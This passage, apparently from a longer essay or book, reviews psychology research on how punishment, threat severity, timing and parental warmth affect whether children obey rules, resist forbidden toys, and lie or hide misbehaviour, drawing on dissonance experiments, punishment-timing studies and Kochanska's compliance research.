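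These findings conflict less than they seem to, because supervision mainly affects p, the chance that somebody notices, while harshness affects c, the penalty when somebody does. A boy whose parents rarely know where he is can get away with more, so he has more to cover up and less fear that anybody will check his story. A boy whose parents watch him closely and hit him hard has fewer chances to misbehave but more reason to lie when he does. Parents who rarely notice anything and react violently when they do may create both problems. Lying may also cause poor supervision, since parents can give up supervising a child who always has a story ready.

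Other results are less consistent. Górriz Eguaras and Ibabe Erostarbe report that a 2019 study by Talwar, Jennifer Lavoie and Angela Crossman found no significant relation between parenting practices and children's lies, and that another team found less lying among children whose parents controlled them more. "Control" can mean checking that homework is finished or shouting until a child cries, so studies that use the word may be measuring different things.

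Prodan and colleagues had 196 Romanian children aged nine to eleven play a trivia game and found that those with rejecting parents were more likely to cheat and to lie. But rejection is a lack of warmth, and a parent can be cold without hitting a child. Children from better-off families also deceived more in this experiment. Prodan and colleagues note that poorer parents tend to be more punitive, so if punishment were the main cause of lying, one would expect poorer children to deceive more.

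The mixture of positive and null results gives a rough idea of how strong the link is. Many of these studies involve a few hundred children. A study of 300 families would miss a true correlation of 0.3 between harsh punishment and lying less than once in a thousand attempts, but it would miss a correlation of 0.1 more often than not. Mixed results would therefore be expected if the correlation lay somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2, provided that the studies measured roughly the same thing. Journals also tend to prefer positive results, which would make the true figure lower still. Even if all of the correlation were causal, a value of 0.1 to 0.2 would mean that harsh punishment at home accounts for 1 to 4 per cent of the variation in how much children lie.

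The difference in lying between the two West African schools corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. The harsher school disciplined children far more severely than most of these families do, so if discipline caused the difference, a larger effect there than in the family studies would not be surprising.

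## Forbidden toys and the strength of the threat

A threat that keeps a child away from a toy may also change how much the child wants it. The economic model leaves this out because it treats g, the gain from misbehaving, as fixed. In the early 1960s, social psychologists proposed that g can fall after a child obeys, and that a mild threat lowers it more than a severe one. If so, a mildly threatened child would have less reason to break the rule once the threat was gone, and so less to hide.

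The researchers in the forbidden-toy studies made their threats before the child could break the rule, unlike Victoria Talwar in her experiment, so these studies can show whether a threat keeps children from breaking it.

### Why a weak threat might do more

The prediction comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957. He proposed that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, and often relieve the discomfort by changing one of them. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, describe the experiment that made the theory famous. In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that a boring task was interesting. Those paid $1 were more likely to say afterwards that the task really was interesting.

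When a person lacks a strong enough outside reason for what he has done, he finds an inner one. Psychologists call this insufficient justification. For example, twenty dollars is a good reason to tell a small lie but one dollar isn't, so a person who lies for one dollar might decide that he meant what he said.

A girl who leaves a toy tank alone knows that she wants it and that she isn't playing with it. If an adult has threatened her with a severe punishment, the threat explains her behaviour and she can go on wanting the tank. If he has said only that he would be annoyed, she has less of an explanation and may decide that the tank isn't much fun.

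Festinger and Carlsmith expressed the idea as a ratio. The amount of dissonance depends on D/(D + C), where D is everything that conflicts with what a person has done and C is everything that supports it. If, for illustration, wanting the tank gives D = 2, a mild threat that adds C = 1 makes the ratio 2/3, or 0.67, while a severe threat that adds C = 6 makes it 2/8, or 0.25.

Dissonance is therefore greatest when the threat is only just strong enough to stop the child. If the threat is weaker, the child plays with the tank, and the theory then predicts the opposite effect. A child who has ignored a warning may justify doing so by deciding that the tank was well worth the risk.

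### Twenty-two children and five toys

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested the prediction on 11 girls and 11 boys at the Harvard Preschool, all about four years old. The experimenter had spent several weeks playing with the children, so they knew him well. He showed each child five toys, including a battery-powered tank, a steam shovel and a set of dishes. He then offered the toys two at a time and ranked all five by which ones the child preferred to play with.

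The experimenter put the child's second-favourite toy on a table, said he had an errand to run, and told the child not to play with that toy. The child could play with the other four. In the mild condition, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe condition, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child "just a baby". The experimenter watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes, came back, let the child play briefly with all the toys, and repeated the ranking.

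Every child went through both conditions, about 45 days apart, and half heard the mild threat first. Some weeks later, 11 children took part in a third session, in which the experimenter forbade nothing and took the second-favourite toy with him when he left.

| Condition | Toy rose in the ranking | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat (the same 22) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
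| No threat, toy taken away (11 of the 22) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Aronson and Carlsmith compared each child's rankings after the two threats and calculated that chance would produce a difference this large less than three times in a thousand.

The severe threat does not seem to have made the toy more tempting, because 64 per cent of the children ranked the toy higher afterwards both when the experimenter threatened them severely (middle row) and when the experimenter just carried it off (bottom row). Aronson and Carlsmith suggested that the children had grown tired of the other four toys, or that the adult had drawn attention to the fifth. On this reading, a mild threat reduced the children's liking for the toy, and a severe one had no effect on it.

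Careless answers could explain some of the falls in ranking. A toy in second place can rise only one place but fall three, so a child who answered at random the second time would usually move it down. But carelessness should have produced falls in every condition, and there were none in the 33 rankings that followed a severe threat or no threat.

Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that children judge a toy partly by how much an adult seems to care about it. An experimenter who would leave for ever if a child played with a steam shovel, or who takes it with him on an errand, would seem to value it more than one who leaves it on the table and would only be annoyed. That could produce the same three rows without dissonance. Aronson and Carlsmith considered that the experimenter might have seemed interested in the toy, but assumed that he seemed equally interested under both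 threats.

The same man also made the threats and took the rankings, so he knew which answers would support the theory. He could have influenced some of them, since he sometimes had to pester a child to break a tie. A wish to please him is a less likely explanation, because children who had just heard a severe threat had more reason to tell him they no longer cared for the toy.

Not one child played with the forbidden toy, although one or two touched it. This is surprising, because most children of this age give in within a minute in the peeking test. Perhaps having four other toys made it easy to wait, or perhaps the children did not want to upset a man they liked. Because both threats worked every time, the experiment cannot show which was better at stopping children. It also cannot show that a threat was necessary, since the experimenter never left the toy in the room and simply asked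 the children not to touch it.

The evidence that the change lasted is weak. Before the second session, 45 days after the first, the experimenter asked each child to rank the toys again. The toy forbidden in the first session had fallen in rank for five of the 11 children who had heard the mild threat and for two of the 11 who had heard the severe one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in three. Aronson and Carlsmith did not expect much from a single threat and thought lasting change would require consistently mild threats over a long period.

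### The robot, several weeks later

A parent cares more about what a child does with a toy when nobody is there than about how the child ranks it. Jonathan Freedman tested this in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He told boys not to play with a very attractive toy robot, threatened them either mildly or severely, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, when the threat no longer applied, a different adult left each boy who had obeyed in a room with the same robot.

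Freedman found that the boys who had resisted under the mild threat were later less likely to play with the robot than those who had heard the severe threat. Ordinary deterrence doesn't explain this difference. If the threat had expired, both groups should have played with the robot equally often. If some fear remained, it should have been stronger in the boys who had heard the severe threat, and they should have played with it less.

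Popular accounts agree that the severely threatened boys were more likely to play with the forbidden toy, but they give different figures. Between two-thirds and four-fifths of these boys are said to have played with it, compared with about 30 per cent of the mildly threatened ones. The result is more convincing if the higher figure is right. Suppose, for illustration, that each group had 20 boys. If 16 of the severely threatened boys and 6 of the mildly threatened ones played, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in 200. If the numbers were 13 and 6, the gap would occur by chance about one time in 18.

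Freedman also ran comparison groups in which the experimenter made the same threats but stayed in the room. Dissonance theory predicts that the strength of the threat would not affect these children's later behavior, because the adult's presence was reason enough to leave the robot alone even when the threat was mild. Freedman found no clear difference between the mild and severe threats in these groups.

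The comparison groups also help with the problem in Aronson and Carlsmith's experiment. If a severe threat worked by making the robot seem precious or the boys resent the adult, it should have worked whether or not the adult stayed. The difference appeared only among boys who had resisted the robot alone, which suggests that something about resisting unsupervised mattered.

Freedman retested only the boys who had obeyed the first time, which could have biased the result. A mild threat may fail to stop the most wilful boys. Excluding them would leave the mild-threat group with a higher proportion of naturally obedient boys than the severe-threat group, and those boys would leave the robot alone later whatever they were told.

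For this sorting to explain the whole difference, roughly half to 70 per cent of the boys given the mild threat must have ignored it. The higher figure assumes that the severe threat stopped every boy on the first day and that 80 per cent of them played with the robot weeks later, leaving 20 in every 100 who resisted. If the mild group began with the same mixture, its 20 resisters would have to make up 70 per cent of the boys who were retested. Only about 29 boys in 100 could then have obeyed on the first day, and the other 71 must have broken the rule. If only two-thirds of the severe group later played with the robot, about half of the mild group must have broken the rule. The experiment depended on boys obeying the mild threat and could hardly have worked if so many ignored it, so sorting probably explains only a small part of the difference.

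Textbooks sometimes merge the two experiments. BCcampus' *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* cites Freedman as evidence that children still rated the forbidden toy lower several weeks later. Freedman's prediction was about whether children would play with the toy, and a boy may leave a robot alone while still liking it just as much. Playing is a better measure than ratings of whether threats lead children to stop.

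### Honesty in a different game

A boy who ignores a robot because it now bores him has not internalised any rule about obeying adults, and a more exciting robot might tempt him again.

In an experiment Mark Lepper reported in 1973, children first resisted an attractive toy under a mild or a severe threat. Later they played an unrelated game in which they could cheat by claiming a better score than they had earned. Those who had resisted under the mild threat cheated less.

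A lower opinion of the toy can't explain this, because the toy had no part in the second game. Lepper's result fits better with self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s as a rival to dissonance theory. Bem argued that people partly learn what they are like by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. A child who leaves a toy alone after a severe threat learns only that he avoids severe punishments, but one who leaves it alone after a mild threat may conclude that he is a good boy who does as he is told, and so be less willing to cheat in a later game.

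Dissonance theory and Bem's self-perception theory differ over whether discomfort is necessary. In dissonance theory, people change their minds to get rid of an unpleasant feeling, whereas in Bem's theory a child can reach his conclusion calmly. BCcampus also applies self-perception to the toy rankings, assuming that the children were somewhat unsure how much they liked the toy. That assumption fits Aronson and Carlsmith's study a little awkwardly, because the children had compared the toy with each of the others a few minutes earlier and ranked it second. Four-year-olds seem more likely to be unsure whether they are good than how much they like a toy they have just ranked.

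Lepper's experiment bears more directly on hiding than the other two, because a child who reports a false score is breaking a rule and lying about it at once. Aronson and Carlsmith had no lies to study, since no child played with the toy, and Freedman measured play with the robot rather than lying.

If the self-perception account is right, it also suggests why a history of severe punishment might encourage children to hide misbehavior. A child who believes he behaves well only to avoid punishment has no reason to behave well when he expects to get away with misbehaving. This is an inference from the theory, though. Lepper measured cheating at one game after one threat, not the effects of a history of severe punishment.

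### Finding a threat that is just strong enough

Parents would find the method hard to use even if all three results are sound. The threat has to be strong enough to stop the child but weak enough that the child doesn't see it as the reason for stopping. A parent doesn't know beforehand what strength will work, and it varies from child to child and day to day.

Suppose three children want to play with a toy, the first with a desire of strength 1, the second 3 and the third 5, and each obeys only a threat stronger than their desire. A threat of 4 stops the first two children, but the third plays with the toy. The threat is about as strong as the second child needed, but so much stronger than the first child needed that it fully explains the first child's obedience.

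Freedman excluded from his analysis the children whom the threat didn't stop, though parents still have to deal with such children. The forbidden-toy results therefore describe only how a mild threat affects children who obey it. They are compatible with other experiments in which stronger punishment kept more children away from a toy, because a severe threat may stop more children immediately, while a mild one may have a more lasting effect on those it stops.

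Aronson and Carlsmith hoped that the effect extended beyond toys. They suggested that parents who threatened only mild punishment for aggression might lead children to think less of aggression, citing studies in which more aggressive children had parents who punished aggression more severely. Those studies were correlational, and aggressive children may provoke harsher punishment, just as lying seems to have done in the Singaporean families. Hitting a brother who has taken his steam shovel also satisfies a stronger wish in a child than playing with the second-best of five toys, so a threat too mild to give him an excuse for obeying might well not stop him.

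### A failed replication of a related experiment

None of these three experiments appears to have had a direct modern replication. Their samples were small by current standards, and psychologists in the 1960s did not register their hypotheses and analyses in advance, so researchers could more easily choose the analysis that gave the most striking result. A large replication of a different dissonance experiment gives further reason for doubt.

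*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested the essay method, which had long been the standard way to study dissonance in adults. Participants write an essay against their own opinion. Some are told they are free to refuse, while others are just told to write it. Dissonance theory predicts that those who feel free will change their opinions more, because they have no outside excuse for what they wrote. Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found this in 1983 with essays about an alcohol ban, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*.

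The new study kept the logic of the 1983 experiment but updated its design. It involved almost 5,000 participants in 19 countries, and the students wrote in favour of higher tuition fees. Buttlar and colleagues report that those who were free to refuse and those who were not both moved about one point on a nine-point scale towards the view they had defended. The difference between these groups was tiny, less than a twentieth of a standard deviation. Students who wrote about a neutral topic changed their opinions less than either group.

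Critics offered two main defences of the theory. One group reanalysed the data and found that students who felt they had a choice changed their opinions more, whichever instructions they had received. But the researchers had not randomly assigned that feeling. A student who came to like the argument for higher fees while writing it might afterwards feel that he had written it freely, in which case the change of opinion caused the sense of choice. Critics also suggested that the offer of a choice means little to people who click "accept" on cookie notices all day. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied to these criticisms. As Buttlar and colleagues summarise the reply, the critics had devised their explanations after seeing the results, and the theory had not predicted them. (David Vaidis, who led the replication, is one of the authors of that summary.)

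The failure matters for the forbidden toys because both methods rely on the idea that an outside reason for acting makes inner change unnecessary. An instruction to write the essay is supposed to provide that reason, as a severe threat does. In the best test of this idea so far, the outside reason made no detectable difference. Anyone who believed the toy results mainly because dissonance theory seemed well established should now believe them less.

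However, the replication did not test threats, children, or what people do weeks later. A researcher's instruction to write an essay is also a much weaker reason to comply than the threat that a favourite adult will leave and never return, so the two groups of students may have differed much less in their reasons than the two groups of children did. The main alternative explanation for the essay results is that students who write arguments for higher fees may persuade themselves, whether or not they chose to write. That explanation does not easily apply to a four-year-old who plays with a fire engine and leaves a toy tank on the table, because the child isn't making arguments against the tank.

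Self-perception theory has the same problem. It also predicts that people who choose to write the essay will infer more about their opinions from it than people who are told to write it, and they did not. A handful of small experiments point the same way, and the best of them has a well-chosen comparison group, but the theory behind them has failed a much larger test in a different setting. A laboratory could repeat Freedman's experiment with several hundred children, count those who disobeyed the first threat as well as those who obeyed it, and ask each child at the end whether he had touched the robot.

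## Punishment early or late, with or without a reason

Nobody carried out the threats in the forbidden-toy experiments, but other psychologists in the 1960s did punish children for touching attractive toys, with a sharp word or an unpleasant noise. They decided at random how to punish each child, then left the child alone with the toys and recorded what he or she touched. Family background and temperament are therefore unlikely to explain why some groups touched the toys less. These experiments are the best evidence that punishment can make a child stop misbehaving, though the psychologists observed each child for only about 15 minutes.

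### Fear of reaching and fear of the aftermath

The main idea came from work on animals. Solomon (1964) reviewed that work in *Punishment* and quoted Hobart Mowrer's explanation of how punishment stops an action. If a rat gets a shock as it presses a lever for food, it comes to fear whatever it saw and felt just before the shock, including the feel of its own movement. When the rat next starts that movement, the fear returns. If it stops, the fear fades, and the relief rewards stopping. B. F. Skinner thought that punishment had no lasting effect, but he described the first half of this process similarly in *Recent Issues*.

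Suppose an adult scolds a boy as he reaches for a toy. He comes to associate anxiety with the intention and the first movement, so next time he feels anxious before he touches anything and can end the feeling by drawing back. If the adult waits until the boy is playing, reaching has already brought him a few seconds of fun, and he associates anxiety with what comes afterwards. Next time he may reach calmly and start to worry only when he has the toy.

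By then the child can no longer hold back, but can still hide the toy or deny having touched it. The theory therefore implies that late punishment does little to help children resist temptation and may give them another reason to hide what they did. This is an inference, because the experimenters recorded whether children touched the toys, not whether they lied about it. The delay matters at home because a mother who finds an empty biscuit tin is usually punishing something that happened hours ago.

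The theory also requires the punishment to depend on what the child does. The psychologist Russell Church (1963) reviewed the evidence and concluded that an unpleasant event suppresses an action more when the action causes it. A child at the harsher West African school, where a forgotten pencil could lead to a beating, had no particular movement to fear. But a reliable link between act and punishment isn't always enough. In *Shocking action*, Eder and colleagues (2017) found that an electric shock that followed an action did not necessarily suppress it, and could even make the action easier to start.

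### Scolding boys as they reached

Justin Aronfreed and Arthur Reber tested the theory in *Internalized Behavioral Suppression and the Timing of Social Punishment* (1965). The experimenter showed schoolboys a series of toy pairs, each with one attractive toy and one dull one, and asked each boy to pick one up and talk about it. When a boy reached for the attractive toy, the experimenter told him no, it was for older boys. He said this to some boys as they reached and to others only after they had picked the toy up. Then he set out a final pair and left the room.

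Most of the boys who were stopped early left the attractive toy alone. Most of those scolded late picked it up, and so did most boys in a comparison group who were not punished. Scolding a few seconds late seems to have had very little effect.

Richard Walters, Ross Parke and Valerie Cane published a similar experiment with younger boys in the same year, and also found that boys punished early touched the forbidden toys less. They showed some of the boys a film of another child playing with such toys. Those who saw the child rewarded touched the toys more than those who saw him punished.

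Besides the difference in timing, boys in the late group held the toy before they were scolded, while boys in the early group were stopped before they could get it. Perhaps the early group gave up reaching mainly because it never got them the toy, rather than out of anxiety.

Experiments suggest that early punishment can be less effective when the reward still follows. *Suppression and recovery of a human response* reports a test in which people received interesting pictures as a reward, and a shock before, during or after them. The shock suppressed their responses least when it came before the pictures. Solomon wrote that a cat that gets a shock while eating may refuse food until it starves, but a cat that has learned that a shock means food is coming may start to eat within five seconds of one. Similarly, a father who snaps "no" when his son reaches for the biscuit tin and then gives in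 may teach him that a scolding means a biscuit is coming.

### Puppies and forbidden meat

Solomon thought dogs and children could be compared directly. He gave a lecture at Vassar on "Conscience and Resistance to Temptation in Dogs and Children" (Vassar, *February 28, 1962*, 1962). He later published *Some Effects of Delay of Punishment on Resistance to Temptation in Dogs* (1968) with Lucille Turner and Michael Lessac.

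The researchers offered puppies a choice between horsemeat, which they loved, and dry pellets, which they didn't much care for. When a puppy went for the meat, the experimenter swatted it with a rolled-up newspaper, either at once or after a delay of five or fifteen seconds. All the puppies learned to eat the pellets while he was there. He then left them hungry and alone with plenty of meat, day after day. The puppies swatted at once avoided the meat for weeks. Those swatted after fifteen seconds ate it within a couple of days, and the five-second group fell in between.

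The groups also behaved differently once they gave in. Puppies that had been hit right away hesitated over the meat but showed little distress once they started eating. Those hit late went to it more readily and then looked frightened, as if they still expected to be hit. This is what the theory predicts, and it is the clearest sign that timing affects when an animal is afraid as well as how long it resists.

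The late group's fear was probably fear of being hit with a newspaper rather than guilt. *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* describes a study in which owners told their dogs not to eat a treat and left the room. The dogs looked no guiltier when they had eaten it than when they hadn't. They looked guilty when their owners scolded them, especially if they had obeyed. Solomon's puppies had nobody in the room to react to, so their fear must have come from what they had learned about the meat. A child who is afraid after taking a biscuit likewise needn't feel that he has done wrong.

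The pellets were important too. Solomon thought that punishment works far better when the animal has another way to get what it wants. In early training, he had noticed that puppies punished for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets would starve when offered only the meat. He called these observations preliminary, and the puppies in the later experiment did eventually eat. He also cited an experiment in which John Whiting and Mowrer rewarded rats for taking one route to food and then punished them for it. Once the rats had stopped, the experimenters opened a second route, and the rats never went back to the old one. A child with nothing else to play with may find a forbidden toy much harder to leave alone.

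### Parke's buzzer

Unlike dogs, most children can follow an explanation. Parke and Walters continued the work on boys and toys in *Some factors influencing the efficacy of punishment training for inducing response inhibition* (1967). Parke's next major experiment, *Effectiveness of Punishment as an Interaction of Intensity, Timing, Agent Nurturance, and Cognitive Structuring* (1969), varied four conditions at once.

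An adult first played warmly with half the boys for some minutes, and was polite but distant with the others. The adult then asked each boy to choose between toys, and a buzzer sounded if he went for a forbidden one. The buzzer was loud for half the boys and soft for the other half. For some it sounded as they reached for the toy, and for others after they had held it for a couple of seconds. Some boys were told only that they must not touch certain toys, while others were also told that the toys were fragile and might break. The adult then left each boy alone with the forbidden toys for 15 minutes, and an observer behind a one-way mirror recorded how soon, how often and for how long the boy touched them.

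Boys who were given no reason touched the toys less if they were punished with a loud buzzer rather than a soft one, and less if they were punished early rather than late. Boys also touched the toys less if the adult had been warm to them. Hearing a reason also reduced touching, and among the boys who heard one, the buzzer's timing and loudness made little difference.

If a boy has been given no reason not to touch a toy, only the unease he feels as he reaches for it holds him back when he is alone, so it helps if the buzzer was unpleasant and sounded at the right moment. A boy who knows that the toy may break can remember this as he reaches, even if the buzzer sounded two seconds too late.

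Warmth may have worked by giving the boy more approval to lose. He could take a buzzer from a friendly adult as a sign that the friendliness was over, while a distant adult had little approval to withdraw.

The reason may have worked because it made a boy think he would be caught, and not because it made him care about the toy. If a fragile toy breaks, the adult will know that somebody has touched it. In the economic model, a greater expectation of being caught would be a rise in p. To rule this out, Parke would have needed a reason that made discovery no more likely, such as that the toys belonged to a child who would be sad to share them.

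Timing may also have had a smaller effect among boys who heard a reason because the reason stopped most of them from touching anything, leaving little touching for the buzzer to reduce. Another problem is that an experiment that varies four conditions at once allows 15 statistical tests on each measure, four for the separate conditions and 11 for their combinations. Chance alone would produce at least one significant result in 15 independent tests 54 per cent of the time, so the problem with Carl and Bussey's eight possible links is worse here. This is a reason to take the broad pattern more seriously than any single combination.

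Parke punished every boy, so he couldn't show whether giving a reason would have worked as well without the buzzer. He did choose at random which boys heard a reason, whereas parents who give reasons at home may differ in many other ways from parents who don't.

### Loud noises and mild threats

Parke's results seem to conflict with Jonathan Freedman's. Parke found that a stronger punishment kept boys away from toys even when the boys were alone. Freedman found that boys who had resisted playing with a toy robot under a severe threat were more likely to play with it later than boys who had resisted under a mild threat.

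The delay before the test probably explains much of this. Parke tested the boys with the toys minutes after they last heard the buzzer, when a loud noise should still have been more frightening than a soft one. Freedman waited weeks, so the fear had time to fade. If resisting the robot under a mild threat had made it less appealing, or had led a boy to think of himself as obedient, that change could have outlasted the fear.

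Parke's boys had also felt the punishment, while Freedman's had only heard about it. A noise can make a boy uneasy about reaching for a toy without giving him anything to think over. Dissonance theory is about how a child explains his own obedience. Even a soft buzzer may be enough of an explanation that he doesn't need to decide he dislikes the toy. Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith's rankings are even easier to reconcile with Parke's results, because they measured how much the children liked a toy, not whether they touched it.

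Freedman also retested only the boys who had obeyed him, while Parke counted everybody. Suppose a severe threat stops 90 boys in 100 on the first day and a mild one stops 60. Suppose too that 70 per cent of the boys who obeyed the severe threat play with the robot weeks later, compared with 30 per cent of those who obeyed the mild one, roughly the figures in popular accounts of Freedman's experiment. Assume that the boys who disobeyed at first play with it again.

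| Of every 100 boys | Severe threat | Mild threat |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the robot alone on the first day | 90 | 60 |
| Still leave it alone weeks later | 27 | 42 |

The severe threat works better on the first day and worse later, so both findings can be true of the same children. With these rates, the mild threat works better later if it stops at least 39 boys in 100 on the first day; if it stops fewer, the severe threat works better on both days.

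Fear does not always fade, though. Solomon reported that as experimenters raised the shocks they gave rats, cats and dogs from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, the effect went from arousal to a temporary pause, then to partial suppression, and finally to complete suppression with no observable recovery. He also noted that animals adapt to punishment that gradually becomes harsher, so it tends to work less well than punishment that is harsh from the start. Parents who start with a mild threat and increase it until it works may therefore make their threats less effective.

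Neither experiment tested this reconciliation, because Parke did not bring his boys back weeks later and Freedman did not sound a buzzer. The reconciliation also depends on Freedman's result, which is the less certain of the two because a related dissonance experiment failed to replicate.

### Learning when punishment is off

Nathan Azrin and William Holz reviewed the animal experiments in a 1966 chapter, also called *Punishment*, and described how punishment can suppress a behaviour only when a signal leads the animal to expect it. For example, a pigeon pecks a key for food under lights of two different colours. Under one light, pecks also bring shocks, and under the other they don't. The pigeon soon pecks very little under the first light but goes on pecking freely under the second.

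The disappearance of punishment can be a signal too. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) explains that William Estes found in 1944 that rats that no longer got food for a response stopped responding sooner if they were also shocked. When the shocks stopped, they began responding again. This encouraged the view that punishment suppresses behaviour only temporarily. Azrin and Holz suggested that the rats might instead have learned that shocks meant no food, and so tried again when the shocks stopped.

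Sometimes this is what an owner or parent wants. Solomon's example was housebreaking, in which a dog learns not to urinate indoors because it can do so safely outdoors. But a boy whose father punishes him only when he sees him hitting his sister may learn in the same way that hitting is dangerous while his father is in the room. He could then hit her when his father is elsewhere, without ever lying about it. This kind of concealment takes much less understanding than lying, since a pigeon can learn to respond only under a particular light.

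Some boys in the toy experiments held back even when the adult was out of the room, which is evidence that they had stopped misbehaving rather than learned to hide it. But they had never been alone with these toys before, and some may have thought the buzzer would still sound if they touched one. A boy who touched one and heard nothing would have learned otherwise. Children at home can find this out any day, so 15 minutes of restraint can't show what a boy will do after he has touched the toy 20 times without consequences.

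Such experiments would be hard to run today. American rules adopted in 1983 generally allow research that offers a child no direct benefit only if the risk is very small, and a review board might well object to a noise designed to frighten a six-year-old. Attitudes to punishing dogs have also changed, and a veterinary task force in AAHA's *Changing behaviors* opposes aversive methods even for ordinary training. In 1964, Solomon had complained that softheartedness was holding back the search for new laboratory punishments, though he conceded that kindness should play some part. Later researchers have mostly watched parents discipline their own children, which is kinder and more realistic but means that the children who get punished are not chosen at random.

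## Willing and supervised obedience in toddlers

Since the 1990s, Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has studied whether the way toddlers obey their mothers predicts what they do once their mothers leave the room. She distinguishes committed compliance, which is eager and continues without reminders, from situational compliance, which lasts only while an adult prompts or watches. A child who shows only situational compliance has learned when he has to obey, much as the pigeon learned to peck mainly when the light meant no shocks.

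### Two tasks and two kinds of obedience

*The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) followed 108 children from eastern Iowa, of whom 101 remained at the end. The children came to a laboratory with their mothers at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. Each mother asked her child to put away a large number of toys after a play session (the "do" request) and to leave alone a shelf of very attractive toys (the "don't" request). The shelf was within easy reach while mother and child had a snack, played and opened a gift.

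Observers coded videotapes of the sessions in 30-second segments. During the clean-up, they recorded committed compliance when a child picked up toys eagerly, moved from one pile to the next without a reminder, or beamed and clapped after putting toys in the basket. They recorded situational compliance when a child worked half-heartedly or drifted back to playing whenever the mother stopped intervening.

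The observers coded behaviour towards the shelf only when the child paid attention to it. They recorded committed compliance when the child looked without reaching, said something like "no-no toys" or turned away unprompted. They recorded situational compliance when the child stopped touching because the mother objected, but was soon hovering by the shelf again.

| Age | Clean-up: committed | Clean-up: situational | Forbidden toys: committed | Forbidden toys: situational |
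|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 14% | 14% | 40% | 9% |
| 22 months | 21% | 27% | 78% | 9% |
| 33 months | 21% | 31% | 90% | 4% |
| 45 months | 29% | 32% | 85% | 4% |

The figures are shares of the coded half-minutes, and the rest were spent in some form of disobedience. Children nearly four years old still disobeyed for about 39 per cent of the clean-up, but for only 11 per cent of the time they spent attending to the forbidden toys.

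Observers mostly agreed about what they saw, but the same behaviour can have different motives. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, a meta-analysis, notes that it can be hard to judge why a child complies. A toddler who claps after filling a basket is probably willing. One who looks at a toy and doesn't touch it may be willing or may be afraid to touch it, and an observer would code him the same way.

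### Why "don't" is easier than "do"

Tidying up requires a child to start a dull job and keep at it, remembering each step, whereas he can leave a toy alone by finding something else to do. Kochanska and colleagues point out that parents enforce prohibitions at an earlier age than requests, so children have had more practice with them. But part of the gap may come from the coding, because a single glance at the shelf without touching counted as committed compliance, while the clean-up required ten minutes of effort.

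Willing obedience in one task was weakly correlated with willing obedience in the other at 14 months, and not correlated at later ages. An earlier Iowa study did find some consistency. Parents who call a child obedient may therefore be thinking mainly of one kind of demand.

The "don'ts" matter more for the question of hiding, because a forbidden touch leaves no trace, while a mother can see that the toys are still on the floor. The experiments with threats and buzzers tested only "don'ts", so their results may not apply to chores.

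### What the children did alone

At 33 and 45 months, each mother asked her child to finish the clean-up alone and went into the next room for five minutes. At every age, she also repeated the ban on the forbidden toys, suggested a dull sorting job, and left the child with the toys for eight minutes. After the first minute, an unfamiliar woman entered, played with three of the toys and left. The researchers used the child's behaviour in these two situations to measure internalisation.

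| Age | Committed compliance in the clean-up and eager tidying alone | Committed compliance with the ban and leaving the toys alone |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | not measured | 0.16 |
| 22 months | not measured | 0.37 |
| 33 months | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 45 months | 0.44 | 0.38 |

These correlations mean that, from 22 months on, willing obedience accounts for 12 to 19 per cent of the differences in how children behaved when alone. Some of the links lasted. Willing obedience to the ban at 22 months correlated at 0.36 with leaving the toys alone at 33 months, and at 0.22 with doing so at 45 months.

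Situational compliance didn't predict good behaviour when children were alone at any age. Children who showed more of it at 14 months were somewhat more likely to play with the forbidden toys at 33 and 45 months (a correlation of 0.24 at both ages). A mother who counted only whether her child obeyed would have combined both kinds of compliance, and would have predicted what he did when she left less accurately than if she had separated them.

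Kochanska and Aksan (1995), in *Mother-Child Mutually Positive Affect, the Quality of Child Compliance to Requests*, studied 103 mothers and children aged 26 to 41 months and found that children who obeyed willingly had also internalised rules more. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, they followed toddlers to preschool age and found that committed (willing) compliance predicted internalisation, while situational compliance, which depends on supervision, did not.

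The supervised and unsupervised tests used the same toys, on the same day and always in the same order, which may explain some of this. A child who found the toys on the shelf boring would have scored well in both. Kochanska and colleagues partly dealt with this by adjusting for how often each child had turned towards the shelf, and committed compliance still predicted leaving the toys alone. They had no similar way to adjust for how much a child liked tidying. The mother was also just behind a door, so some children may have left the toys alone because they feared she would come back.

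Nobody asked the children afterwards whether they had touched anything. So these studies are evidence about whether toddlers stop misbehaving, but they can't show whether supervised obedience later leads to lying.

*From compliance to self-regulation*, which used data on 1,364 American children, describes self-regulation as progressing from situational to committed compliance. On that account, a toddler who tidies only when prompted may be on the way to tidying willingly. The clean-up figures fit this fairly well, since both kinds of compliance rose with age, and Kochanska and colleagues regard even situational compliance as an achievement before age two. But in their data, the children who complied situationally early on were not the ones who later behaved well alone.

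### From a warm relationship to good conduct

Kochanska's explanation of committed compliance begins with how mother and child get along when nobody is breaking a rule. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, describe a "mutually responsive orientation", in which parent and child cooperate and enjoy being together. They propose that a child in such a relationship wants to do what the parent asks, so he can obey without feeling that he has given in, which matters to a toddler who is trying to be independent.

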